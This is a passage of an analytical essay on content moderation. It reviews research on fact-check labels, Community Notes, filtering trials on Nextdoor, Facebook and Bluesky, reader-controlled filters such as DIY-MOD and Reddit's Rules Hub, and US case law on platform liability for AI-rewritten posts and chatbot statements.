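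Kominers and Shapiro suggest that this is one reason third-party fact-checking has been short-lived. They collected the past rules of 13 large platforms and found that policies on privacy, copyright and spam mostly dated from around each platform's launch, while fact-checking came late and was less common. X and Meta have since ended it or cut it back sharply. Kominers and Shapiro acknowledge that cost is another likely reason, because fact-checking takes a lot of human work.

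But people don't seem to ignore labels nearly as much as they could. In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, Martel and Rand (2024) combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Each participant judged true and false news posts, either without labels or with warnings on most of the false ones. Maldita.es' *Fact-checking works* (2024), published by a Spanish fact-checking organisation, gives the size of the effects:

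| Participants | Fall in belief in false posts | Fall in willingness to share them |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.6% | 24.7% |
| Those with low trust in fact-checkers | 12.9% | 16.7% |

The second row shows that the labels reduced both belief and sharing among distrustful people, so they don't seem to think the labels mean nothing. The Psychologist reports two explanations from the researchers. People may doubt fact-checkers in general but still believe a particular warning, or they may worry about looking foolish if they share something with a warning on it. The second explanation fits the figures quite well, because the labels reduced distrustful people's sharing more than their belief, while they reduced belief more than sharing among participants as a whole.

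These participants were answering questions in a study, where a label is hard to miss and sharing has no consequences. Kominers and Shapiro, who know of the experiments, say they have found no direct evidence from real platforms that third-party fact-checking improves outcomes. Maldita.es cites Meta's figure that at least 53% of European users who are about to share a post decide not to when they see a fact-checker's warning. Some of those people would have changed their minds at any prompt that interrupted them, and without a comparison group we can't tell how many.

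Labels can still have an effect because most readers aren't trying to defeat the moderator, although the theory is right that a label guarantees nothing.

### Community notes on X

There is better field evidence on Community Notes, X's system for letting users write corrections to each other's posts. A note appears under a post only if enough people with different views rate it helpful. This requirement may earn the notes some of the trust that professional fact-checkers lack. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites an experiment in which people of all political beliefs found such notes more trustworthy than bare flags like "Checked by fact-checkers".

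*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,078 posts from 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. Notes appeared on 6,757 of them. The study compared each of these with posts that had been spreading similarly but never got a visible note.

| Measure | Fall after the note appeared | Fall over the post's whole life |
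|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% |

The columns differ because notes arrive late. The average post had 1,975 reposts with a note and would have had 2,234 without one. The difference of 259 is nearly half of the reposts that would have come after the note appeared, but only about an eighth of the total. This implies that roughly three quarters of the reposting happened before anyone saw the note.

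Comparing posts with and without notes is imperfect, because raters may find it easier to agree on a note about an obvious fake, and obvious fakes may lose their appeal sooner anyway. But X's own randomised test, which Slaughter and colleagues cite, found that notes made people 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost misinformation. Other results are less consistent. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* mentions a study that found a 61% reduction in the spread of misleading posts, and a later one by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement. Delay could explain some of the disagreement, since a study that measures from the moment of posting will find a much smaller effect than one that measures from when the note appears.

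Many false posts never get a note. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) warns that raters avoid posts that take effort to check, which would leave the more plausible falsehoods uncorrected.

Notes also don't seem to change the later behavior of the people who receive them. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note. They compared users whose posts got a visible note with users who wrote similar posts whose notes never appeared. After a first correction, the number of original posts changed by −0.1%, with a margin of error under three percentage points either way. There was also no significant change in misleading posts.

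The quarter of accounts that had been posting the most misleading material, as judged by a GPT model, posted 10.2% more after the note. They may also have posted about 8.3% more misleading material, but the evidence for this is weaker. The link between misleadingness and extra posting held after Chuai and colleagues corrected for having examined 14 characteristics, which reduces the risk that it was a chance finding. These users may have felt provoked or enjoyed the attention.

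### Two trials on Nextdoor

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours who sign up with their real names and addresses. Each trial involved 100,000 people and hid offensive content from half of them.

The 2022 trial hid comments in American members' threads if another member had reported them and a classifier had scored them as likely violations. Members could choose to show the hidden comments, but did so less than 1% of the time. Views of offensive comments fell by only 12%, mostly because people had read many of them before anyone reported them. Hiding comments had no significant effect on 11 other measures, including visits, reading, posting and offensive posting.

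A 12% cut may have been too small to change anything, so in the trial that began in November 2023 in four English-speaking countries, software hid offensive text without waiting for reports. Perspective scored posts and comments almost as soon as people wrote them, and the software hid from the newsfeed anything that scored 0.7 or more. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, and views of offensive comments fell to about 70% below the other group's level. Again, there was no reliable change in how often people visited, how much they read or what they posted.

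The possible exception is the average toxicity of the comments people viewed, which fell by 4.8% in the group with the filter and 2.6% in the group without it. The p-value was .005, so a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 200 tests if the filter had no effect. But Grüning and Katsaros ran 13 such tests in this trial. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result like this by luck would be about 6%. Even if the difference is real, it isn't a change in anyone's behaviour, because hiding the most toxic comments should lower the average toxicity of the rest almost by definition.

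Grüning and Katsaros conclude that the second trial rules out a weak filter as the explanation for the lack of effects. This seems too strong, because there was very little offensive content to hide. In the group without the filter, about one in 1,750 viewed posts and about one in 400 comments counted as offensive. Most people's Nextdoor would look the same with 95% of that content removed.

The trials could also have missed some fairly large effects. Grüning and Katsaros calculate that they could reliably detect a change as small as 0.02 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from one another). That is about 7% of the average number of visits in the second trial, but roughly half the average number of offensive comments written, which are rare and come from a few people. So the trials are good evidence that hiding offensive posts doesn't drive away a large share of users,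 but much weaker evidence against it making people somewhat more polite.

### Deleting and hiding comments on Facebook

The Nextdoor trials changed what readers saw. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) examines what happens to the author and the conversation when software acts on a comment, using 412 million comments that American adults posted on Facebook in the summer of 2022.

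Facebook's software scored each comment for violence and incitement. It hid comments that scored above one threshold, so people saw them only if they changed a setting to show all comments. If a comment scored above a second, higher threshold, the software deleted it and warned the author. Those who had recently broken the rules also could not post for a day.

Comments just above and just below a threshold are nearly identical, so the researchers could compare them almost as if Facebook had chosen at random which to delete. If the deletion threshold were 0.90, for example, they would compare what happened after comments that scored 0.901 and 0.899. Some comments above the threshold were not deleted and some below it were, so the researchers divided the jump in later behaviour at the threshold by the jump in the chance of deletion.

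Among people with no recent violations, deletion cut the number of comments hidden or deleted over the next week by about half. They had 0.12 fewer such comments, compared with an average of 0.23 for those just below the deletion threshold. They also posted less at first, but after four weeks they were posting about as much as before and still breaking the rules less often. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, other participants also broke the rules less.

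Hiding had no detectable effect on any of these outcomes. For authors without recent violations, the estimates largely rule out a reduction of more than about 0.01 violations in the following week, less than a tenth of the effect of deletion.

The software deleted the worse comments and hid the milder ones, and the study measured each effect only at its own threshold, so the results don't show how hiding and deleting the same comment would compare. Deleting a milder comment might have less effect than the study found, or hiding a worse one might have more. The study may also underestimate the full effect of deletion, because it compared deletion with hiding rather than with leaving the comment alone.

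### An extension that hid toxic posts

Platforms rarely let outsiders experiment on their users, but researchers can use a browser extension to change what people see. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people who used Facebook, Twitter and YouTube on a computer. For six weeks, half of them had an extension that silently hid any text it scored above 0.3 for toxicity. This removed about 7% of the posts, comments and replies they would have seen.

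People used the platforms a little less. An index of engagement, which combined measures such as time, clicks and reactions, fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Time on Facebook fell by 9.2%, or 1.3 minutes a day, and people saw 27% fewer ads there. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. A platform that hides posts may therefore lose money and lead some users to spend more time on sites that don't.

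The extension also seemed to make its users more civil. The average toxicity of what they wrote fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension left their own posts alone. If seeing less toxicity makes people write less of it, hiding an insult from one reader also helps the people that reader talks to.

People may read toxic posts without being glad they did. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. But there were signs that they wanted more money to read hateful posts in future than to read neutral ones. Swearing didn't raise the amount they wanted, and people found the posts with swearing more entertaining. So a fall in engagement doesn't show that hiding toxic posts made people worse off.

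### Why do the results differ?

It helps to separate the studies that changed what readers saw from those that acted on authors.

| Study | Who was affected | What happened | Later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nextdoor, 2022 | Readers | Views of offensive comments fell by 12% | No clear change |
| Nextdoor, 2023–24 | Readers | Views of offensive posts fell by 95% | No clear change |
| Browser extension | Readers | 7% of all text disappeared | Less time on Facebook, and more civil posts |
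| Facebook, hidden comments | Authors and threads | Fewer people saw the comment | No clear change |
| Facebook, deleted comments | Authors and threads | The comment went and its author got a warning | About half as many violations the next week |
| Community notes | Authors | A public correction appeared | No clear change |

The studies of readers differ most obviously in how much the software hid. The extension removed about one item in 14, while on Nextdoor offensive posts and comments were a small fraction of 1% of what people viewed. The extension used a much lower threshold, and people are probably ruder on Facebook and Twitter than on a network where neighbours know each other's addresses. The studies also measured civility differently. The extension experiment used the average toxicity of everything people wrote, which can reflect small changes in tone. Grüning and Katsaros counted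 the posts and comments bad enough to qualify as offensive.

Grüning and Katsaros prefer the explanation that hiding fails because nobody tells the author. This fits the Facebook results, where deletion came with a warning and hiding didn't, but it can't explain the Nextdoor results. Those trials assigned the filter to readers, so an author's own group didn't affect how many people could see their posts. The trials therefore compared people who saw more insults with people who saw fewer, and did not test what happens to people whose own insults are hidden.

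The results for community notes suggest that telling authors what is wrong with a post isn't enough to change their behaviour either. Authors who get a note can see what others think is wrong, and so can everyone else, yet they carry on much as before. Facebook's warning came with the loss of the comment and the prospect of a suspension, which may explain most of its effect. The subject may also matter, because someone who has just threatened a neighbour probably knows it was wrong and may regret it, whereas someone who posts a false claim often believes it. That would fit the modest success of Twitter's prompts to reconsider rude replies, which carried no penalty.

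The good behaviour of other people in short Facebook threads needs a further explanation, because they got no warning and saw no sign that a comment had been hidden. They may have behaved better because there was no threat left to answer, or because the person who wrote it had calmed down. A trial that hid the same kinds of comments from everyone, but told only half of the people who wrote them, would largely settle which explanation is right. Grüning and Katsaros also say that such a version still needs testing.

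### Is sparing readers reason enough to hide a post?

If hiding posts doesn't reliably improve anyone's behaviour, the main argument for it is that people don't have to read them. That seems like a good enough reason by itself, since someone called a moron by a stranger gains nothing from reading it.

However, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) found that hiding toxic posts made readers feel worse. The experiment used a similar extension on Facebook, X and Reddit, with a threshold of 0.33 on Perspective. After six weeks, people with the filter scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on symptoms of anxiety and depression than people without it. On the standard questionnaires, this was 0.7 points out of 21 for anxiety and about 1 point out of 27 for depression. The share with at least moderate symptoms on either scale rose by 12 percentage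 points.

Some participants had a version that hid a similar amount of material at random, and their symptoms didn't get worse, so annoyance at gaps in the feed probably doesn't explain any worsening in the other participants.

The researchers think the filter cut people off from those around them. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, and symptoms worsened more among people whose feeds came largely from personal acquaintances. The filter had almost no effect on people who mainly used Reddit, where users gather around topics. Most of the hidden political posts that clearly took a side were from the reader's own side. So the filter was hiding friends' furious posts about the election as well as attacks by strangers, and readers presumably never found out why their friends were upset.

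This one experiment gives reason to doubt that a cleaner feed is always better for the people reading it, but it doesn't show that insults are good for them. Only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled were in the main analysis, although people dropped out at similar rates with and without the filter. Participants were mostly heavy computer users, and they hadn't asked for a filter or been told what it did. We also can't conclude much from the experiment about the targets of sustained abuse, who have much more to gain from not reading it.

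A threshold of 0.33 catches anything that a third of people would call toxic, including plenty of swearing and political anger that the reader might want to see. Sparing readers is a weak reason to hide all of that silently, but a much better reason to hide an insult aimed at a particular person, as long as readers can see that something is hidden and can open it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues suggest labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to look, or moderating posts from friends more lightly than posts from influencers. People who want a stricter filter can choose one.

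Hiding a post behind a click doesn't remove information in Kominers and Shapiro's sense, since anyone can open it. This hardly matters for an insult. On Nextdoor, people almost never switched the hidden comments back on, so most of Dana's neighbours probably wouldn't see the word "moron" behind a grey bar. But the site should remove a post that contains her address, because even if only five of 1,000 people click the grey bar, those five are likely to include whoever wanted to find her.

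## Should the platform, the community or the reader set the filter?

Only a rule that applies to everyone can keep a person's home address from someone who wants to turn up at their door. Readers can set their own filter for swearing, because some people enjoy it and others hate it, and hiding it on one reader's screen doesn't hide it from anyone else.

| Who sets the filter | Who has to live with it | What happens to the post for other people | How a reader can avoid it |
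|---|---|---|---|
| The platform | Everyone on the service | The same thing | Leave the service |
| A community | Those who take part in it | It stays allowed elsewhere on the service | Use another community |
| A labelling service | Its subscribers | Nothing | Unsubscribe |
| The reader | That reader | Nothing | Switch it off |

Many services combine these approaches. Reddit, for example, has platform-wide rules that its staff enforce, and asks people to follow the rules of any community they take part in.

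### A filter in the reader's own words

Some people have good reasons to avoid posts that no platform would ban. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh interviewed 12 of them for *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, mostly about phobias, trauma and painful life events. One had a phobia of jewellery. Another, after a miscarriage, dreaded friends' pregnancy announcements. A man with an eating disorder wanted to see his friends at restaurants without seeing the food.

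All 12 wanted direct control over what they saw and found the usual tools too crude. One pointed out that blocking the word "epilepsy" to avoid flashing images would also block conversations in which people with epilepsy support each other.

Rashed and Jahanbakhsh then built DIY-MOD, a browser extension for Reddit that changes posts only on the reader's screen. The reader describes what they want to avoid, such as spiders, and the software can reply with a question to narrow this down, for example to close-ups of spiders. The reader also chooses how sensitive they are, whether the filter covers text, images or both, and whether it lasts a day, a week or indefinitely.

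When the reader opens Reddit, the extension intercepts the posts before they appear, usually 25 at a time, and a language model on a server compares them with the filter. If the text of a post matches, the software can blur a phrase, rewrite a passage or cover the whole text with a warning. In a picture, it can blur or cover an unwanted object, such as a spider, swap it for a leaf, erase it and fill in the background, or repaint it in an Impressionist style.

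For each matching picture, the software usually makes three versions. A model scores them on how natural they look, how much of the original meaning they keep and how safe they should feel to that reader. It takes points off for trivialising a serious subject, such as by redrawing a war photograph as a cartoon. The reader sees the highest-scoring version, with a badge saying "Modified by DIY-MOD", and can click through to the original.

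If every attempt fails, the reader sees the original picture with the badge on it. Some participants treated the badge as a cue to look away, but that is unlikely to help the interviewee who threw and broke her phone when she saw a centipede, and who said, "I react before I even realize I've really seen it." Covering the picture would be a safer fallback.

### What happened when people tried it

In the first user study, 15 people browsed their own Reddit feeds with DIY-MOD for about an hour. They said they felt more in control and that the badges were essential for knowing what the software had changed. Some came across nothing that matched their filters, so a few went looking for content that did. The software often fell back on a warning for text, because if a whole post is about the thing a reader wants to avoid, no rewrite can remove the subject and keep the meaning.

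In the second study, 12 of the same people each compared two altered versions of each of 10 to 15 posts. One was the version the software ranked highest, and the other was picked at random from the next four. People preferred the top-ranked version about 63% of the time for images and 79% for text, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Participants were more satisfied when they could tell roughly what a post was about and then stop thinking about it. One liked a vaccine infographic with the needle erased, because the position of the hand still showed that a baby was getting an injection. Another said that blurred text "makes me want to know more", which is a bad result for a filter.

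Rashed and Jahanbakhsh also checked 150 posts that the software had marked as modified. It had changed all 75 of the texts. Of the 75 images, it had left nine unchanged or edited the wrong part, and four others didn't match the reader's filter, so it got 62 right, or 83%. The audit didn't measure how many spiders the software missed, because it covered only marked posts. A changed text may also no longer mean what its author intended.

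These studies show that some people with specific sensitivities want such a tool, but not that it improves anyone's health. Both were short, and neither compared DIY-MOD with hiding the posts. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that avoiding something indefinitely could do harm and suggest letting readers gradually weaken their filters.

### What might a reader miss?

A reader who filters out a subject may miss facts they need. One interviewee, a veteran with PTSD, found any political content distressing. If he filtered out all of it, he might not hear about a change to veterans' benefits.

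Whether this is a good objection depends on what the reader would do without the filter. The woman who had lost a pregnancy stayed offline for months, so a filter that let her come back would have given her more information. For someone who finds the other side's opinions annoying, a filter mostly takes information away. Some participants worried about building their own "echo chamber", and one was glad that the software sometimes failed.

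Rashed and Jahanbakhsh reply that changing a post is different from hiding it, and that people might read more of their opponents' arguments if software softened the hostile wording. That is plausible, but they haven't tested it. Softened wording could also make an opponent seem like more of an ally than they are. The badge would help with this, as would blurring the insult instead of replacing it with something friendly.

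Threats need an exception here too, so a reader who has asked not to see violence should still get a specific warning about a threat to them.

### Does it matter if only one copy changes?

Authors may object that a reader-side filter still attributes words to them that they didn't write. I worry less about this than about a rewrite shown to everyone, because the reader asked for the change and nobody else sees it.

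But a reader's filter can affect other people when the reader replies. Suppose someone writes "Only an idiot would build this bus lane", and Dana's filter changes it to "This bus lane has problems." Dana replies, "Thank you for putting it so politely." Everyone else sees the original and will think she is being sarcastic. A filter that rewrites text should therefore show the original, or at least offer it, before the reader replies to a post or quotes it.

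Hiding the post avoids this problem, and an author can hardly complain, since freedom of expression doesn't include a right to make a particular person read you. But some authors may prefer an altered copy to losing a reader. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh leave open when authors would see a change as considerate and when as a distortion.

### Who does the work?

A more serious objection is that reader control makes the targets of abuse protect themselves. If 50 people insult Dana, she has to set up the filter, correct its mistakes and keep it up to date, while the people who insulted her do nothing. Her neighbours can still read the insults. Reader control is a poor substitute for a platform rule here, and Rashed and Jahanbakhsh themselves note that people widely expect platforms to deal with targeted harassment.

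Setting up a filter can also mean telling a company something very private. DIY-MOD needs no account and stores filters in the browser by default. But its server compares posts with the filter, so a description such as "pregnancy announcements, because I had a miscarriage" has to leave the reader's computer.

Sharing filters would save people some work. DIY-MOD lets people export theirs as a file, and one participant wanted to give hers to a parent with the same phobia. Another feared that people would judge her by her filters. Communities and labelling services let people share the work without each having to publish a list of what upsets them.

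### Reddit's Rules Hub

On Reddit, volunteer moderators write and enforce each community's rules. Their main automatic tool, Automod, usually looks for particular words or patterns. In August 2026 Reddit announced a wider release of Rules Hub, which uses a language model to judge whether a post or comment breaks the "intent" of a rule (Horne, 2026, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*). A forum with a rule against personal attacks could use Automod to catch "moron". Rules Hub might also catch the sarcastic "Brilliant planning, Dana, only three crashes this week", or might mistake it for praise.

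Moderators choose which rules the software enforces. For each rule, they decide whether the software should send suspected violations to a review queue, filter them or remove them automatically, according to Reddit's statement in Hutchinson (2026), *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*. They can try a rule on old posts before switching it on, and read logs of what the software did.

This lets moderators trust the model with some rules and not others. Suppose they review 100 flags under each of two rules, and disagree with three of the advertising flags and 40 of the personal attack flags. They could then let the software remove adverts but review suspected attacks themselves. Any community could collect its own figures this way.

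Reddit had tested Rules Hub with more than 700 communities by August and then opened it to all new ones. The company says the tool isn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. Scott's short news brief, *Reddit mods*, quotes a moderator who found that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their community's eight rules. One moderator's experience is limited evidence about the rest of Reddit, but it is consistent with the company's caution. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that Reddit has promised not to change existing enforcement until moderators have helped test the replacements.

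Even then, communities would control only part of the process. Moderators may write a rule such as "be civil", but Reddit uses its own model to interpret it, and civility means something different in a boxing forum than in a support group for widows. According to The Next Web, Reddit also plans to bring all trusted automation into its own systems, which could make it harder for moderators to use a different model.

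People who dislike a community's rules can leave, but in a town with one busy forum they would have nowhere comparable to go.

### Subscribing to someone else's judgement

The social network Bluesky lets readers choose a moderator without moving to another community. A labelling service attaches labels such as "rude" to posts, and each reader decides whether the app should hide posts with that label, put a warning on them or just show the label. One reader may therefore hide a post that another reader of the same thread still sees, and the post's text stays the same.

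Anyone can run a labelling service on Bluesky, and anyone can subscribe to it. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation* (2026) describes this arrangement as "stackable". Bluesky's *Labels and moderation* explains that services can invent their own labels, so people with a fear of spiders could run one that labels only spiders. Bluesky separates labelling from storing people's data partly because someone who knows a community well may not be able to run a server.

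There is little evidence that many people use these services. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) counted 62 labelling accounts in May 2024, about six weeks after Bluesky opened the system to outsiders, but that count doesn't show how many people use them.

Newer figures are available for Bluesky's custom feeds, which let readers choose who selects their posts. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) reports that the median feed had three subscribers and only 121 feeds, or 0.2%, had more than 1,000. The most popular feed had 50,757 subscribers, while Bluesky had about 41 million users at the end of 2025. Labelling services may attract more or fewer subscribers than feeds, but it would be unwise to assume that people will use an option just because it exists.

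Running a labelling service is also expensive. *Last Week in Bluesky* (2025) notes that moderation is hard to fund, and that ROOST, an initiative to build free safety tools, was considering how to help outside labellers. *Bluesky Community Guidelines Input* (Keller, Husovec and Knodel, 2025) also treats costly work as an obstacle to distributed moderation. If volunteers run out of money or patience and stop, their subscribers lose the protection they relied on.

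### Defaults decide for most people

Bluesky's own labelling service is on for every user from the start, but readers have to find and subscribe to any others. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* that this limits the reach of outside services. So for most readers, the quality of the default service probably matters more than the number of alternatives.

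Bluesky's default service labels sexual content much faster than rudeness. Bluesky (2026) reports that it applied 16.49 million labels in 2025, about 95% of them automatically and most of them for sexual content. People applied the "rude" labels by hand. Singh and colleagues found that a "porn" label typically appeared within about seven seconds of the post, while a "rude" label took a median of 8.4 days. A reader who chooses to hide rude posts will still see many of them, because the conversation is over before the label appears.

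The service also leaves many harmful posts unlabelled, and a reader's settings can't filter those. Singh and colleagues agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 labelled posts. But when they read 1,000 random posts, they found 4.5 times as many harmful ones as the service had labelled. They judged the posts themselves, and other people might have been less strict.

Readers can't change some settings. Bluesky runs separate services for certain countries to comply with national law, and people connecting from those countries can't adjust them. When Singh and colleagues counted, the services for Germany, Turkey and Brazil had issued only 115 labels in total.

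A default can have a large effect even if readers can change it. Suppose 1% of 1,000 readers ever change the setting for insults. If the site hides insults by default, 990 people won't see them, but if it shows them by default, only ten won't. Nextdoor users rarely used the switch for showing hidden comments, which could mean that nearly everyone was happy with the filter or that hardly anyone noticed the switch.

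In October 2025 Bluesky began putting toxic replies behind an extra click, unless they came from someone the reader follows. Daily reports of antisocial behaviour then fell by about 79%, according to Bluesky. This suggests that changing one default affected what many people saw, without any of them setting up a filter. It doesn't show that anyone became politer, because people can't report replies they haven't opened.

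A platform has to choose a default however many settings it offers, because showing everything is also a default. It could ask new users a plain question, such as whether they want to see insults from strangers, and make the answer easy to change later. For users who skip the question, a reasonable default would be to hide only direct insults and let readers click to see them.

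## What notice, appeal and legal responsibility follow?

A reader who sets her own filter can switch it off when it makes a mistake, but an author whose comment a platform has hidden or rewritten depends on the platform to tell her and to consider her complaint. If a rewrite harms a third party, a court may also have to decide who wrote it. American law is most useful on that question, and European law on notice and appeals.

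### Section 230 and the missing "not"

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, prevents courts from treating a website as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. If a commenter libels someone, that person can sue the commenter but generally not the site. The law also protects a site's good-faith efforts to restrict objectionable material.

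The legal protection for hosting covers only what other people provide. A company that is partly responsible for creating or developing a statement also counts as its provider, so a site could lose protection for a statement if editing it makes the site a co-author.

The best-known answer comes from the Ninth Circuit's *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008). Roommates.com required people looking for a room to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children. *Roommates.com Denied 230 Immunity by Ninth Circuit En Banc (With My Comments)* (Goldman, 2008) reports that the judges voted 8 to 3 against immunity for some of the site's activities. The site had written the required questions itself. It kept its immunity for whatever people chose to write in an open comment box.

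The court also said that a site can correct spelling, remove obscenity or trim a post for length and keep its Section 230 immunity, as long as the edit has nothing to do with what makes the post unlawful. But if a user writes that a man "did not steal the artwork" and the site deletes "not", the edit makes the sentence libelous and the site loses that immunity.

A platform that loses immunity can still win the case, as Roommates.com did in 2012, when the Ninth Circuit held that housing discrimination law doesn't cover the choice of a roommate.

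### Edits that hide a crime

Deleting "not" can make a lawful message unlawful. The classified-ads site Backpage allegedly made ads for illegal sex look lawful, which judges have found harder to classify.

In 2016 a federal appeals court in Boston treated Backpage's rules about forbidden terms and its removal of hidden data from photographs as ordinary editorial choices. Backpage's motives made no difference, because other people had created the harmful content. Two years later a trial judge there let one of three teenagers continue her suit. She alleged that Backpage had reworded an ad to suggest she was an adult when she was 15, according to MediaPost's *Backpage Must Face Suit By Sex Trafficking Victim, Judge Rules*.

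The judge was less troubled by another alleged edit, from "Latina shorty" to "exotic Latina". "Shorty" was supposedly slang for a child, but Goldman (2018) explains in *District Court Ruling Highlights Congress’ Hastiness To Pass ‘Worst of Both Worlds’* that the judge saw nothing apparently illegal in "exotic". A Florida court also let a suit against Backpage go ahead because the plaintiffs had alleged that the company materially contributed to the ads. Techdirt's *Yet Another Court Says Victims Don't Need SESTA/FOSTA To Go After Backpage* (2018) complains that this court never explained where Backpage had crossed the line.

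One could reconcile these rulings by distinguishing between adding a false statement, such as calling a 15-year-old an adult, and deleting a warning sign, such as "shorty", which only leaves the reader knowing less. I doubt this distinction matters much, since a police officer scanning the ads could miss a child either way.

Section 230 also doesn't remedy the false sense of allyship. Changing a hostile "she" to "he" probably breaks no law, so the site would not need immunity.

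### Who accused the plumber?

Suppose Rosa pays a plumber $600 for ten minutes' work and posts a review: "Hale Plumbing fucking robbed me. $600 for ten minutes!" Most readers would take "robbed" as an angry way of saying the price was too high, and American courts generally don't treat obvious exaggeration as a statement of fact.

The review site's software removes the swearing and makes the rest sound calmer. It then publishes the false accusation "Hale Plumbing stole $600 from me" under Rosa's name.

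Rosa never wrote in her complaint that Hale stole anything. Nobody can sue the software, so the obvious defendant is the company that chose it and published the result. Under the reasoning in *Roommates.com*, the company would probably lose its immunity because its edit created the accusation. Hale would still have to prove the other elements of libel, including that the company was at fault. Rosa could reply that she never published the accusation, though that defense would be weaker if she noticed the change and then shared the review with her friends.

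| What the site publishes | Who supplied the accusation of theft | Would Section 230 protect the site? |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa's original | Nobody, if readers recognise the exaggeration | Yes |
| "Hale Plumbing robbed me. $600 for ten minutes!" | Rosa, if anyone did | Probably |
| "Hale Plumbing stole $600 from me", without asking her | The site | Probably not |
| The same sentence, after Rosa clicks "accept" | The site and Rosa | Uncertain |

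The edit in the second row is less safe than it looks. The Ninth Circuit gives removing obscenity as an example of a harmless edit, but here the swear word helped show that Rosa was exaggerating. Without it, "robbed" looks slightly more like a factual claim.

Rosa's consent in the last row means Hale could sue her too, but it doesn't obviously release the site from liability. The site suggested the word "stole", and a company that suggests libellous wording to a customer has helped to write the libel, even if the customer agrees to it.

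### Recent rulings on AI that rewrites

The closest real dispute to Rosa's is about advertising. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors said that scam ads on Facebook and Instagram led them to buy a Chinese penny stock. They alleged that the scammers used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates more text and images from an advertiser's message. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) describes three rulings by the same judge.

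In March 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the investors' case on Section 230 grounds. He wrote that the tool would not have produced the wording without the scammers' inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta." On the same day he dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth*, in which the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread scam ads, but the scammers alone had written the lies in them.

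The investors' win in March lasted less than three months. In June the judge accepted Meta's argument that a federal securities statute barred the state-law claims if the false statements about shares were partly Meta's own. For the March ruling he had assumed the allegations were true, so nobody has proved that Meta's tool wrote any of the false statements.

Even so, the March reasoning fits a comment rewriter fairly well, because the software added the word "stole" to what Rosa had inspired. Meta also argued that it couldn't have known the ads were suspicious because software, not a person, had reviewed them. The judge called this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use the software. Goldman thinks the question of when a machine "knows" something deserved more careful treatment. That seems fair, but a review site would be unwise to rely on Meta's argument.

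Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, contrasts *Bouck* with *Ryan v. X*, in which a court in the same district held that a site did not lose its protection by using generative AI for moderation. The firm advises platforms to label AI-generated text, keep it separate from what users wrote, and avoid rewrites that steer content.

Some courts use a looser test, under which sites could lose immunity for much smaller edits. In a case about the data company LiveRamp, the judge held that immunity doesn't apply when a defendant "contributes to or shapes" the content. Goldman (2026) objects to this wording in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*. The objection is reasonable, because even trimming a long comment shapes it. The *Roommates.com* test is better because the site is liable only for harm that its edit caused.

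Labels need no such test, because the platform writes them. If a site wrongly labels a message "pronoun corrected" or a true review "false", the accusation is the site's own statement.

### Is a chatbot's answer protected speech?

When a chatbot's own answer contains a false accusation, there may be no human author to share the blame. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that Section 230 doesn't cover such answers. It describes a Minnesota solar company's suit over an AI summary in Google's search results, where customers allegedly read that the state attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices.

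Developers can still win under ordinary libel law. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a case about false statements by ChatGPT. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), the court relied on ChatGPT's warnings that it can be wrong and on OpenAI's efforts to reduce invented answers. Hale's customers would have read a plain sentence under a real customer's name, with no such warning.

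Other cases are still testing what counts as fault. The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over statements by its AI tools. His theory, which Calvert (2026) calls "sensational" in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, involves chatbot output that allegedly implicates Google.

The First Amendment might protect a developer even where Section 230 doesn't. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the makers of a chatbot app after her teenage son's suicide. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) explains that the defendants compared the app's characters to those in video games. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*. But she let the company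 assert its users' right to receive that output.

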